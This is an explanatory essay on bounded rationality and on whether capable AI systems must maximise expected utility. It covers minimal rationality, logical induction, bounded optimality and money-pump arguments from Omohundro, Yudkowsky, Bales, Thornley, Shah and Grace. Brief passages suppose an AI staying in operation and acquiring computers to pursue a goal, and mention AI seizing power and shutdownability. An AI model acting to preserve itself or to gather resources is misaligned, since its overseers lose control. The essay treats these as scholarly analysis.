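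The calculation shows only that truth tables are hopeless for this task. A person's beliefs about bears have little to do with their beliefs about postage, so we can check the two separately, and many sets of beliefs have quicker tests. But no known method is quick for every set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes a famous conjecture which implies that no such method exists.

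Some philosophers reply that perfect consistency can still be the ideal, much as physics students start with frictionless surfaces, and that people are more rational the closer they come to it. Cherniak thinks this comparison is too generous. Real gases behave roughly like ideal gases, but nobody is even roughly like a perfectly rational agent, who would find most of mathematics trivial. Trying to become such an agent would also be irrational, because checking every belief would leave no time for more urgent things, such as staying alive.

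### Minimal rationality

Cherniak instead proposes minimal rationality, which requires an agent to make "some but not necessarily all" of the sound inferences that seem useful to it, given its beliefs and desires. The agent must also remove some, but not necessarily all, of the contradictions among its beliefs.

For example, suppose someone is said to believe that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that they live below the dam and will drown if it breaks. They want to live, but they never conclude that the dam will break, so they do not leave. If they generally failed to make useful inferences like this, Cherniak would say that they did not have these beliefs. Making many useless inferences, such as from "it is raining" to "it is raining and it is raining", would not change that.

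Cherniak argues for this standard by ruling out a weaker one and a stronger one. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes wants to find a photograph that an opponent has hidden, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire". The opponent runs straight to the hiding place. Holmes could predict this because he assumed that the opponent would infer that the photograph was about to burn. If believers did not have to infer anything, he would have had no reason to expect the opponent to run there. If they had to infer everything that follows from their beliefs, an opponent who was sometimes forgetful would not count as having beliefs, and Holmes would have had no beliefs to base a prediction on.

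"Some but not all" is vague, and Dennett had asked what could fix a standard anywhere between nothing and perfection. Cherniak answers that the particular creature's psychology sets the standard, since some inferences are easier for it than others and some of its beliefs are more likely to come to mind together. A man who is thinking both that he is playing the trumpet and that his playing angers the landlord should easily conclude that the landlord will be angry. If he learned about the landlord last month and has not thought of it since, it is quite ordinary for him to miss this conclusion.

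On this view, different creatures could find different inferences easy. *The Universality of Logic* argues against Cherniak that all rational creatures share some logical abilities, which none of them could find too difficult. Cherniak leaves open whether every believer must be able to infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q". Ludwig's point about what it takes to understand "and" suggests that at least a few abilities are universal, though they may be very simple.

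*The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* describes a more exact way to limit inference in computers. Level 0 contains only what is written in the system's knowledge base. Level 1 adds conclusions drawn from level 0, level 2 adds conclusions drawn from level 1, and so on. A designer can decide how many levels a robot has the resources to compute.

Cherniak sets a higher standard for reasoning well than for having beliefs. A fully rational person would make every inference that is both feasible and apparently useful, but would rightly ignore the great majority of the sound inferences available.

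### Living with contradictions

Sometimes it is reasonable to keep a contradiction even after noticing it. The author in the preface paradox is 99% sure of each of 100 claims and also expects the book to contain at least one mistake. The author could become consistent by deciding that the book has no mistakes, but that is probably false. Withdrawing a claim would mean giving up something 99% likely to be true. To be 99% sure that the whole book was right, the author would need to be about 99.99% sure of each claim, which is unrealistic in most subjects.

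In classical logic, however, a single contradiction is a disaster, because it entails every other statement. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. The proof takes only two steps:

1. The museum is open. (Believed.)
2. The museum is not open. (Also believed.)
3. Either the museum is open or the moon is made of cheese. (This follows from 1, since "A or B" is true whenever A is.)
4. The moon is made of cheese. (This follows from 2 and 3 by disjunctive syllogism, the rule that placed Ann at the concert.)

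The same steps would prove any other claim about the moon. A logically omniscient agent with one contradiction among its beliefs would therefore believe everything, so its beliefs would not help it decide what to do.

People don't reason like this. Someone who believes that the museum is open has no use for the third line, so a person who makes only useful inferences will not reach the fourth. Cherniak also points out that people tend to recall different beliefs in different situations, so two conflicting beliefs may never come to mind together.

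Mathematicians can even reason sensibly about things they know to be impossible. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of asking what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Since the theorem is true, classical logic allows any answer. A mathematician is more likely to reply that non-modular elliptic curves would exist, which is sensible because the theorem's proof works by ruling out such curves.

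An ordinary database avoids explosion because it mostly looks things up and draws few conclusions. If it holds two dates of birth for the same customer, a search may return the wrong one, but other customers' records are unaffected. A system that draws conclusions needs some way to limit the effects of a contradiction. In *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (2024), the system ranks its premises by reliability. When several premises together contradict a less reliable one, it drops the less reliable one. It works from the most reliable premises downwards, so it never has to restore a dropped premise.

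If the museum visitor trusts the sign most, then the calendar, and then an old guidebook that gives the opening hours, the visitor should stop believing the guidebook. If the visitor cannot say whether the calendar or the guidebook is more reliable, the logic keeps only what follows under both rankings. The visitor then believes that the museum is closed, but has no view on whether it is Monday. Logic does not supply the ranking, which fits Harman's point that logic alone cannot settle which belief to give up.

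### Uncertainty about logical facts

Coherence is at least as demanding as consistency. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Someone who has not worked it out should presumably think that this is about 10% likely. But the rules of probability do not allow a statement to be less probable than something that implies it:

$$\text{if } A \text{ implies } B, \text{ then } P(A) \le P(B)$$

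In classical logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth. So if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a coherent agent must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, a coherent agent must be certain that it isn't. The sensible answer of 10% is incoherent in both cases.

This differs from uncertainty about a coin toss, which no amount of thinking can resolve. Anyone with enough time can work out the digit without making any observations. Ordinary probability theory has rules for learning from observations but not for learning by thinking, because it assumes that the agent has already done all possible thinking. A bookmaker who had worked out the digit could also make a certain profit from someone who had not, so only a logically omniscient agent would be safe from every sure loss.

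Thinking can also make a good reasoner look incoherent. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article about advanced AI, gives the example of asking an agent how likely a theorem is to be true. Suppose the agent answers 30%. It is then asked how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma (a smaller result that helps to prove a larger one) are both true. The agent realises that the lemma would make the theorem much easier to prove, and answers 60%.

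The agent's probabilities did not conflict at any one moment, though it seems to have made the same mistake people make in the Linda problem. If someone now asked about the theorem alone, the agent would say at least 60%. Arbital concludes that perfect coherence takes more resources than any finite agent has and that some weaker version probably applies to advanced agents, but acknowledges that much about the weaker version is still unknown.

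### Logical induction

Logical induction partly fills this gap. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner that assigns a probability to every sentence in a mathematical language and revises these probabilities every day. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems as it proves them. The reasoner should learn to predict many of these theorems long before the proofs arrive.

To define good predictions, Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a sentence a probability of 75% must buy or sell shares in it at 75 cents. Traders are computer programs that look for patterns in the prices and try to profit from them.

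Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never risks losing more than $5. By day 1,000 it has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and its profit grows by 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. If there is a proof that at least one of two sentences is true, and their shares cost 20 cents and 30 cents, then ten shares of each cost $5 together and must be worth at least $10.

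A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. To make this precise, Garrabrant and colleagues collect every value that the trader's holdings could have, given what has been proved so far:

$$\left\{ \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big) \;:\; n \in \mathbb{N}^+,\ \mathbb{W} \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \right\}$$

- $\overline{\mathbb{P}}$ is the full history of the reasoner's prices.
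- $T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})$ is what the trader buys and sells on day $i$ at those prices, including the cash it pays or receives.
- $D_n$ is the set of theorems proved by day $n$.
- $\mathbb{W}$ is a way of labelling every sentence true or false, which determines what each share is worth.
- $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ is the set of labellings that make all of those theorems true and respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not".

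The trader exploits the reasoner if these values have a lower limit but no upper limit. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to compute its trades for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this criterion. For any single trader, the program can find prices at which the trader would not buy or sell anything. Such prices exist only because traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. Otherwise, a trader could buy a sentence like "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, so the sentence would have no stable price. The program then combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and sets prices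 that this combined trader cannot exploit.

Many other properties follow from the criterion, usually because a trader could exploit a reasoner that lacked them. For example, the price of each sentence must eventually settle. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. If the reasoner could think forever, the prices it settled on would also satisfy all the rules of probability.

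The reasoner also learns patterns much faster than it could prove them. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof of this, and take longer and longer to run on later inputs. After enough cases, the reasoner becomes confident about new ones long before the program finishes, because otherwise traders could profit by buying those shares cheaply and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated correct results without proving them. Where there is no pattern to find, the reasoner learns the right frequencies. If the later digits of pi are hard to predict, it eventually gives each one about a 10% chance of being a 7.

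*Logical Induction* lists 17 requirements that philosophers and mathematicians have suggested for this kind of reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their program to meet only two of them: that a computer can run it, and that nobody can exploit it in practice. They then proved it meets ten more. This is good evidence that being hard to exploit is closely related to reasoning well. No program could meet all 17, because some are incompatible with each other.

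The results show little about how well the reasoner does on any particular day. It may hold incoherent probabilities for a very long time before it learns a pattern, and it has no guaranteed protection against traders with more computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues call their program "ultimately impractical". It has to deal with more traders every day, and it cannot concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision, as an agent with ten seconds to act would need to.

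### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, treat thinking time as part of the problem. A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest expected utility, but finding that action takes time. A program guaranteed to find the right chess move may take $10^{50}$ times too long. An agent could try to work out how long to think about each decision, but this also takes time, and may be harder than the original decision.

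Russell and Subramanian therefore ask which program is best for a particular machine. They call an agent bounded-optimal if it runs a program $p^{*}$ such that

$$V(p^{*}) \ge V(p) \quad \text{for every program } p \text{ the machine can run}$$

$V(p)$ is how well things turn out on average when the machine runs program $p$ in the situations it might face, including any harm caused by being slow. Unlike perfect rationality, this standard can always be met. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ programs, and at least one of them has the best average results in tournament chess, even if nobody knows which.

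One of their examples has three procedures for making a decision. The first takes 2 seconds and earns an average reward of 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and an agent that has not finished a procedure by then earns nothing. The third procedure gives the best decisions, but it has only a 30% chance of finishing before the deadline, so running it alone earns $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ on average. Running the second alone earns $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Running all three from fastest to slowest also earns 0.25, and no other order does better.

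Russell and Subramanian deliberately do not require the agent to reason logically, because they judge it by what it does. A bounded-optimal program might skip a consistency check, or use a rule of thumb that sometimes contradicts its other beliefs, if the time saved matters more than the resulting mistakes. It would be more careful when mistakes are serious and it has plenty of time. Their proofs cover only simple agents that run a fixed list of procedures, and finding the best program for a more complicated agent may be very difficult.

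The best program also depends on the machine's speed. If the machine in the example were twice as fast, the third procedure would take 3.5 seconds and meet the deadline 65% of the time. It would then earn about 0.46 on average and the second about 0.38, so the slower, more accurate procedure would be better.

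## The argument that inconsistent agents lose, so capable agents will be consistent

Looking for contradictions takes time, so a finite agent can be right to leave some alone, but contradictions can also harm it. Many people who worry about advanced AI have argued that an agent with inconsistent preferences will needlessly lose things it values, and that a capable agent would not tolerate this for long. If they are right, a highly capable AI would have to behave consistently, however it worked internally.

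Omohundro (2007) gave an early version of the argument in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*. He held that AI systems able to improve themselves would converge on a design from John von Neumann's work in economics, in which an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky then developed the idea. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) divides the argument into steps and criticises each one.

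### The four axioms

Expected utility theory describes an agent only if its preferences meet four conditions, called axioms. The axioms are about prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Leaving an umbrella at home, for example, might give someone a 20% chance of staying dry and an 80% chance of getting wet.

1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects. Offered a week in Rome or a new bicycle, it prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent. It never finds them incomparable.
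2. Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Someone who ranks onions above pineapple on a pizza, and pineapple above mushrooms, must rank onions above mushrooms.
3. Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that probabilities stop mattering. Take someone who prefers a skiing holiday to a week at home, and a week at home to a broken leg. They will go skiing if the risk to the leg is small enough, and stay at home if it is large enough.
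4. Independence: a preference between two things does not change when each becomes part of the same gamble. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss for tea or water to a coin toss for coffee or water.

The last two are easier to state exactly in symbols. Here $A \succ B$ means that the agent prefers A to B, and $pA + (1-p)C$ is a gamble that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. All probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1.

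$$\text{Continuity: if } A \succ B \succ C, \text{ then for some } p \text{ and } q,\; pA + (1-p)C \succ B \succ qA + (1-q)C$$

$$\text{Independence: if } A \succ B, \text{ then for every } p \text{ and } C,\; pA + (1-p)C \succ pB + (1-p)C$$

In the 1940s von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if it gave every outcome a utility and always chose the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

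$$EU(a) = \sum_{s \in S} Cr(s)\, U(s_a)$$

- $S$ is the set of ways the world might be.
- $Cr(s)$ is how likely the agent thinks it is that the world is in state $s$.
- $U(s_a)$ is how much the agent values what happens if it does $a$ in that state.

The agent does not have to calculate this sum or have any numbers in its head. The theorem also does not show that an agent loses anything by breaking an axiom. To argue that it does, philosophers and economists describe cases in which someone accepts a series of trades, each attractive on its own, and is certain to end up worse off.

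### Losing money for certain

Arbital adapts one of these cases from Omohundro. Someone prefers being in San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, each strongly enough to pay $50 for a taxi ride. Starting in Berkeley, they ride to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley. They have spent $150 to end up where they began, and they still want to go to San Francisco. Their preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity.

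Violations of independence are less obvious. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) uses a version of a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais, in which people make two choices:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Most people choose A the first time and B the second. No set of utilities fits both answers. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of $m$ and $5 million a utility of $n$. Then the two answers require

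$$m > 0.9n \quad \text{and} \quad 0.45n > 0.5m$$

Doubling the second inequality gives $0.9n > m$, which contradicts the first. The second choice is the first choice preceded by a coin toss, since half of 90% is 45%, so independence requires the same answer both times.

A switch that starts at A can turn this into a loss. In one minute somebody will toss a coin. On heads you win nothing, and on tails you get whichever option from the first choice the switch is set to. Before the toss you face the second choice, so you prefer B and pay a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, you face the first choice, so you prefer A and pay another penny to move the switch back. You have then spent two cents to leave the switch where it was. If the coin lands heads, you have wasted one cent.

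Someone who saw the second offer coming could save both pennies by leaving the switch alone, but philosophers have built more elaborate cases in which even people who know every offer in advance lose money. Another defence is that certainty feels good and the feeling is worth paying for. Yudkowsky accepts that people can value this feeling and that expected utility theory has no place for it. But he doubts that one minute of comfort is a wise reason to give up a good chance of another $4 million.

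Inconsistent beliefs can lose a person money in the same way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it stays dry. If they buy both for $1.20, exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If they had put both chances at 40%, they would have sold the two tickets for 80 cents and then had to pay out $1.

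The same mistake also leads to bad ordinary trades, which matters because nobody has to bet on the weather and real bookmakers don't buy and sell at the same price. Suppose someone offers this person nine-tenths of an apple if it rains and nine-tenths if it doesn't, in return for one whole apple. By their figures the offer is worth $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 1.08$ apples, so they take it.

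An inconsistent agent can waste resources even when nobody is exploiting it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as he can. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, while a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy costs $1 million and saves one. If the administrator pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines, he saves one life with money that could have saved 30. To avoid this, he must act as if he put a roughly constant price on a life, even if he has no figure in mind and would find the idea offensive.

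### From losses to a prediction about AI

Bales sets out the argument with three premises, which he calls exploitability, avoidance and informativeness:

1. Exploitability: for each axiom, an agent that violates it will accept some series of trades that guarantees a loss.
2. Avoidance: no one will be able to do this to artificial general intelligence.
3. Informativeness: knowing that an AI behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps people to predict what it will do.

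If the first two premises are true, an advanced AI will satisfy all four axioms, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then implies that it will act as if it maximizes expected utility. The proof doesn't need Informativeness, but the conclusion would be useless without it. Bales rejects all three premises as stated, though he thinks weaker versions may hold.

### Whether every axiom prevents a loss

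Nobody has found a way to guarantee a loss for an agent that violates continuity. The closest case, which Bales takes from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, is an agent that would rather have $10 for certain than any gamble between $1,000 and death, however small the chance of death. It also prefers $999.99 for certain to $10, so it must prefer $999.99 to every such gamble.

If the agent now faces a gamble with a 90% chance of $1,000 and a 10% chance of death, it will give up a penny to remove the risk and take $999.99. It would give up the same penny to remove a risk of 1%, 0.1%, or one in a trillion. This looks odd, but the agent lowers its risk of death each time, so the trade is not a sure loss. Bales calls this "quasi-exploitation".

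Advanced AI might behave like this without being incompetent. Bales imagines one built to promote wellbeing that counts the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a fixed sum to reduce any chance of such suffering. If a swindler promised it an infinite benefit for £100, the AI could refuse because the swindler is probably lying and the £100 might do more good elsewhere.

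One could drop continuity, since mathematicians have models of choice without it. But fewer axioms put fewer limits on what an agent might do. Some researchers even want AI to violate continuity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends utilities in which one value can outrank any amount of another.

Bales thinks the other three axioms do have money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disagrees about one of them, completeness. One of his examples is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might not prefer either one to the other. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as they would prefer a $10 note with a dollar added to a $10 note alone. If they still have no preference with the dollar added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential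 gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

A gap seems to let this person lose money for nothing. Suppose they start with the egg and a dollar. They have no preference between that and the album, so they may swap. They also have no preference between the album and the egg alone, so they may swap again, leaving them with the egg but not the dollar.

Thornley answers that an agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. The owner of the album has turned down the egg with a dollar, so they may not accept the egg without it, and they keep the album. This never requires them to act against a preference, because they did not prefer the egg to the album. Thornley argues that the rule works in general for an agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards from the last choice to the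 first.

If he is right, the argument also loses its support for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley says that Omohundro overlooked the completeness axiom, and that later writers often claimed to have theorems linking expected utility to avoiding loss when those theorems either assumed complete preferences or did not mention loss. Dutch books do involve a sure loss, but they concern beliefs and do not limit what an agent may prefer.

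Yudkowsky replied that if an agent has no preference between two things, he can swap them in whichever direction helps him complete a money pump, and the agent won't object. Thornley's rule gives the agent a reason to object. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the theorems need completeness but thought that leaving it out of an informal summary was not a major error.

A better reply is that in real life an agent seldom knows which offers are coming, so it may have to settle its preferences in advance or risk choosing a plan that is worse than another it could have followed. Thornley answers that an agent with complete preferences can also be unlucky and end up with something worse than it might have had. That is true, but an agent can be unlucky even with a good plan, and the two sides still disagree about whether his rule leads to bad plans.

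Even if the rule works, an agent still needs logic to follow it. The agent has to remember everything it has turned down, compare each new option with that record and think several moves ahead, while an agent with a simple ranking doesn't need to remember anything. Critics add that the more options an agent following the rule refuses, the more it acts as if its preferences were complete. This may be why Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purpose of predicting behaviour.

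Thornley thinks incomplete preferences could be useful because they might help developers train an AI that lets people shut it down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* adds that current training hides people's incomplete preferences. Developers collect data by asking people which of two answers is better, and generally do not let them say that the answers are incomparable. A perfectly rational person who must choose anyway can then appear to reason badly.

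### Whether capable AI would avoid every loss

The argument that AI will avoid sure losses is that developers will work hard to make it competent, users and investors will abandon less competent systems, and AI will help to improve its successors. Sure losses make a system less competent, so these pressures should remove them. Bales agrees that some will be removed, but gives several reasons to doubt that all of them will be.

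Successful organisations often have inconsistent preferences. Many company boards decide by majority vote, for example. Suppose three directors rank three plans like this:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob to choose Z over X. Each director's preferences are consistent, but the board's preferences form a circle, like the taxi passenger's. Democracies can also go in circles when one government reverses the choices of the last. Many companies and countries still use voting despite fierce competition, so either the losses are small in practice or voting has advantages that outweigh them.

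Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder. Psychologists have found that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms, while people violate them in various ways, possibly because people notice and care about more features of their options. An animal that cares only about the amount of food can rank its options easily. A person choosing a house cares about price, light, neighbours and the journey to work, and so has many more chances to be inconsistent.

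The benefits of perfect consistency are also smaller than they seem. An inconsistent agent loses to a money pump only if somebody operates it, and that person must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to trade. People who want to exploit others usually have easier methods, which also work on perfectly consistent agents. For example, fraudsters lie, employers use their economic power, and armies make threats.

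Bales accepts that events can sometimes lead an agent into a sure loss even when no one is trying to cause it. He thinks this justifies only a limited protection, which would probably arise naturally. For an AI that spends money or computing time all day, as Robert does, even that limited protection might cover a lot of its behaviour.

Making an AI consistent takes effort that developers could instead spend teaching it about the stock market, which might save it more money. Following expected utility theory exactly also takes too much computation if the agent describes the world in fine detail, though the agent can come close by using a coarser description.

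An inconsistent AI may have a reason not to build a consistent successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor must drop one of these preferences, and might end up preferring A to C. It would then pay to exchange C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see its successor as paying to make things worse.

Bales concludes that advanced AI will probably move towards maximizing expected utility without fully doing so. It should come close in situations it meets often, and closer still where someone is likely to take advantage of it. It would then avoid the tricks people know how to play, but might remain vulnerable to other tricks.

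*Contra "Strong Coherence"* goes further and argues that a single fixed utility function is an unnatural design for any intelligent system. People, animals and large AI models all seem to have many values that influence them in some situations and not in others. The essay argues that anyone who expects advanced AI to maximise utility should explain why none of these do so already. One reply is that an agent with many values can keep them from interfering with each other without replacing them with a single function. Another is that such an agent might build a utility maximiser even if it never became one.

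### Yudkowsky's weaker claim

Yudkowsky claims on Arbital that people will not be able to predict any particular large incoherence in a sufficiently optimised agent, not that advanced AI would be perfectly coherent. If people can foresee a mistake, the agent can foresee it too, with little effort. If the mistake is serious enough for people to care about, the agent would probably benefit from removing it.

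A strong chess program may still make mistakes, but a beginner cannot predict which moves will be mistakes, so the beginner does best to assume there will not be any. For the same reason, Yudkowsky thinks people should treat an advanced agent as coherent when they try to predict what it will do.

He lists several exceptions:

- Some incoherences might do the agent no harm, so it would have no reason to spend even a little computing power on removing them.
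- There are so many possible designs for a mind that some highly optimised ones probably depart from the theory anyway.
- There might be something better than probability theory and decision theory that humans have not discovered.
- Developers might get a powerful system by running known methods on a huge amount of computing power, and then prevent it from improving itself or building other agents.

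The last exception matters most if capable AI comes mainly from larger computers rather than careful design. Such a system could be powerful and still make mistakes that people can foresee. Yudkowsky also advises developers not to rely on coherence for safety unless they have other safeguards.

His claim avoids most of Bales's objections because it allows for any number of incoherences that people cannot foresee, but it therefore predicts less. It also applies only to agents that have been optimised enough, and it gives no way to tell which agents those are. A chatbot that answers two wordings of the same question differently is an easy counterexample unless one says it is not yet optimised enough. The claim would be easier to test if measurements showed models becoming more consistent as they became more capable.

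### Whether any behaviour is ruled out

Bales's objection about informativeness would apply even if advanced AI satisfied all the axioms. Suppose an agent pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem circular, but it may want a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, and be happy to pay for them. In that case it has lost nothing. Likewise, the taxi passenger might enjoy touring the Bay Area and be happy to pay the fares.

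*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah's 2018 essay, makes the point in general. Take any agent at all, and let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ an action it might take next. Then define its utility function like this:

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would in fact do } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A utility function can give the highest possible score to whatever the agent does. A robot that twitches at random maximises this function, and no one can lower its score. So if all we know about an AI is that it maximises some utility function, we cannot predict whether it will seize power, write poetry or twitch.

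The philosopher John Broome had discussed a similar problem in 1993, without reference to AI. He imagined a man called Maurice who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice can deny that his preferences are circular by saying that staying at home is two different outcomes, because it is merely restful when the alternative was Rome but cowardly when the alternative was mountaineering. If people can always divide outcomes in this way, nobody ever violates transitivity. Broome's solution was to treat two outcomes as different only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. This makes it possible to violate transitivity again, but only by adding a judgement about which preferences are reasonable.

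If agents could care only about the state of the world at a given moment, and not about how it got there, Maurice and the taxi passenger would have no excuse. But this restriction would also exclude sensible goals, such as wanting to walk the whole length of a coastal path rather than just be at the far end.

Some defenders of the original argument reply that training would remove strange preferences about histories. Developers reward AI for results, such as winning a game or writing a program that runs, and a system that spent its time going in circles would score badly. This is a good reason to expect AI to care about results, but it comes from how people train AI, not from the axioms. Shah agrees that people are likely to build AI with goals, and denies only that the mathematics of choice proves it.

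Bales similarly argues that expected utility theory becomes useful for predicting an AI's behavior once we know something about what the AI values. For example, an AI whose utility function gave one point for every game of chess won, at any time and in any place, would have a reason to stay in operation and acquire more computers. We can predict this mostly because we know that the AI wants to win as many games as possible. Bales therefore recommends using expected utility theory alongside other models, including less formal ideas about goals.

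### Grace's reply: a pressure towards coherence

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but objects that it misses a connection between coherence and having goals. Grace (2021) proposes such a connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Shah shows that coherence does not rule out any behaviour, but Grace replies that it can still make some behaviour much more likely, which is what matters for a prediction.

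Her reply depends on the difference between an agent's behaviour and the preferences that cause it. She describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple have a reason to resolve their disagreement, and once they do, they will probably drive off.

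An agent can be in conflict with itself in the same way. In another of Grace's examples, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot go to the morning classes. If the assistant really wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has failed by its own standards and has a reason to change, even though one could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence of purchases.

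Grace expects such changes to make an agent more effective at pursuing roughly the goals it already had. Suppose an agent sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes as worth fifteen. If it becomes consistent, it will probably settle on a value such as twelve. It is much less likely to start caring about one exact sequence of trades, or about something unrelated to the balls. It will also get more of what it wants, because it no longer undoes its own work. Grace compares this to a company that stops bringing in a new chief executive with different plans every week.

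This answers Shah's objection for agents that already have something like preferences, but not for the twitching robot if nothing inside it wants anything. It also doesn't show how strong the pressure is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary also by Grace, lists what must be true for the pressure to change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hidden among many preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to be worth its attention. The agent must also be able to alter its own preferences, and it must respond to the loss by becoming more consistent.

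The last condition is easy to overlook. The taxi passenger approved of each ride, so they could conclude that spending $150 to go in a circle was a good idea. Inconsistent preferences can justify almost any trade, just as a contradiction in classical logic entails every statement. In practice, people who notice they are going in circles tend to stop, but the axioms alone do not explain why.

Developers and users also push an AI to be consistent, because they do not want it to waste their money. But Grace thinks the pressure to be consistent may often be weak, since people have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still give inconsistent answers to Allais's puzzle. She adds that the human record may be a poor guide to AI, because computers have quickly learned some things that took humans far longer.

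## Whether more capable AI models behave more consistently

Yudkowsky and Grace expect capable agents to become more consistent, while Bales expects them to become only partly consistent. Researchers have tried to measure whether AI models become more consistent as they become more capable, but they use "coherent" and "consistent" to mean several different things, and the answer depends on which one they measure.

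### Ranking animals, people, organisations and machines

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that smarter agents are more coherent, because people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet yet constantly sabotage their own plans. He proposed instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the "hot mess theory of intelligence". To test it, he recruited 14 people who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

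Four participants listed 60 well-known AI models, non-human organisms, people and institutions. Five participants then sorted the list by intelligence, and six others sorted it by coherence. None of the participants knew the hypothesis. Sohl-Dickstein explained coherence with three questions: how well a single fixed utility function would explain the entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how well the entity avoids being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

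Sohl-Dickstein's survey covered living creatures, organisations and AI models. Within each group, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot. He also suggests that people may find clever entities harder to understand. For example, a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but we can follow fewer of its plans.

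The three questions can also have different answers. Anything with one simple goal does well on the first two, so a thermostat does better than Google. The third is about parts that work against each other, as in someone who keeps making the same resolution and breaking it. A person with many interests may do badly on the first two without undermining themselves.

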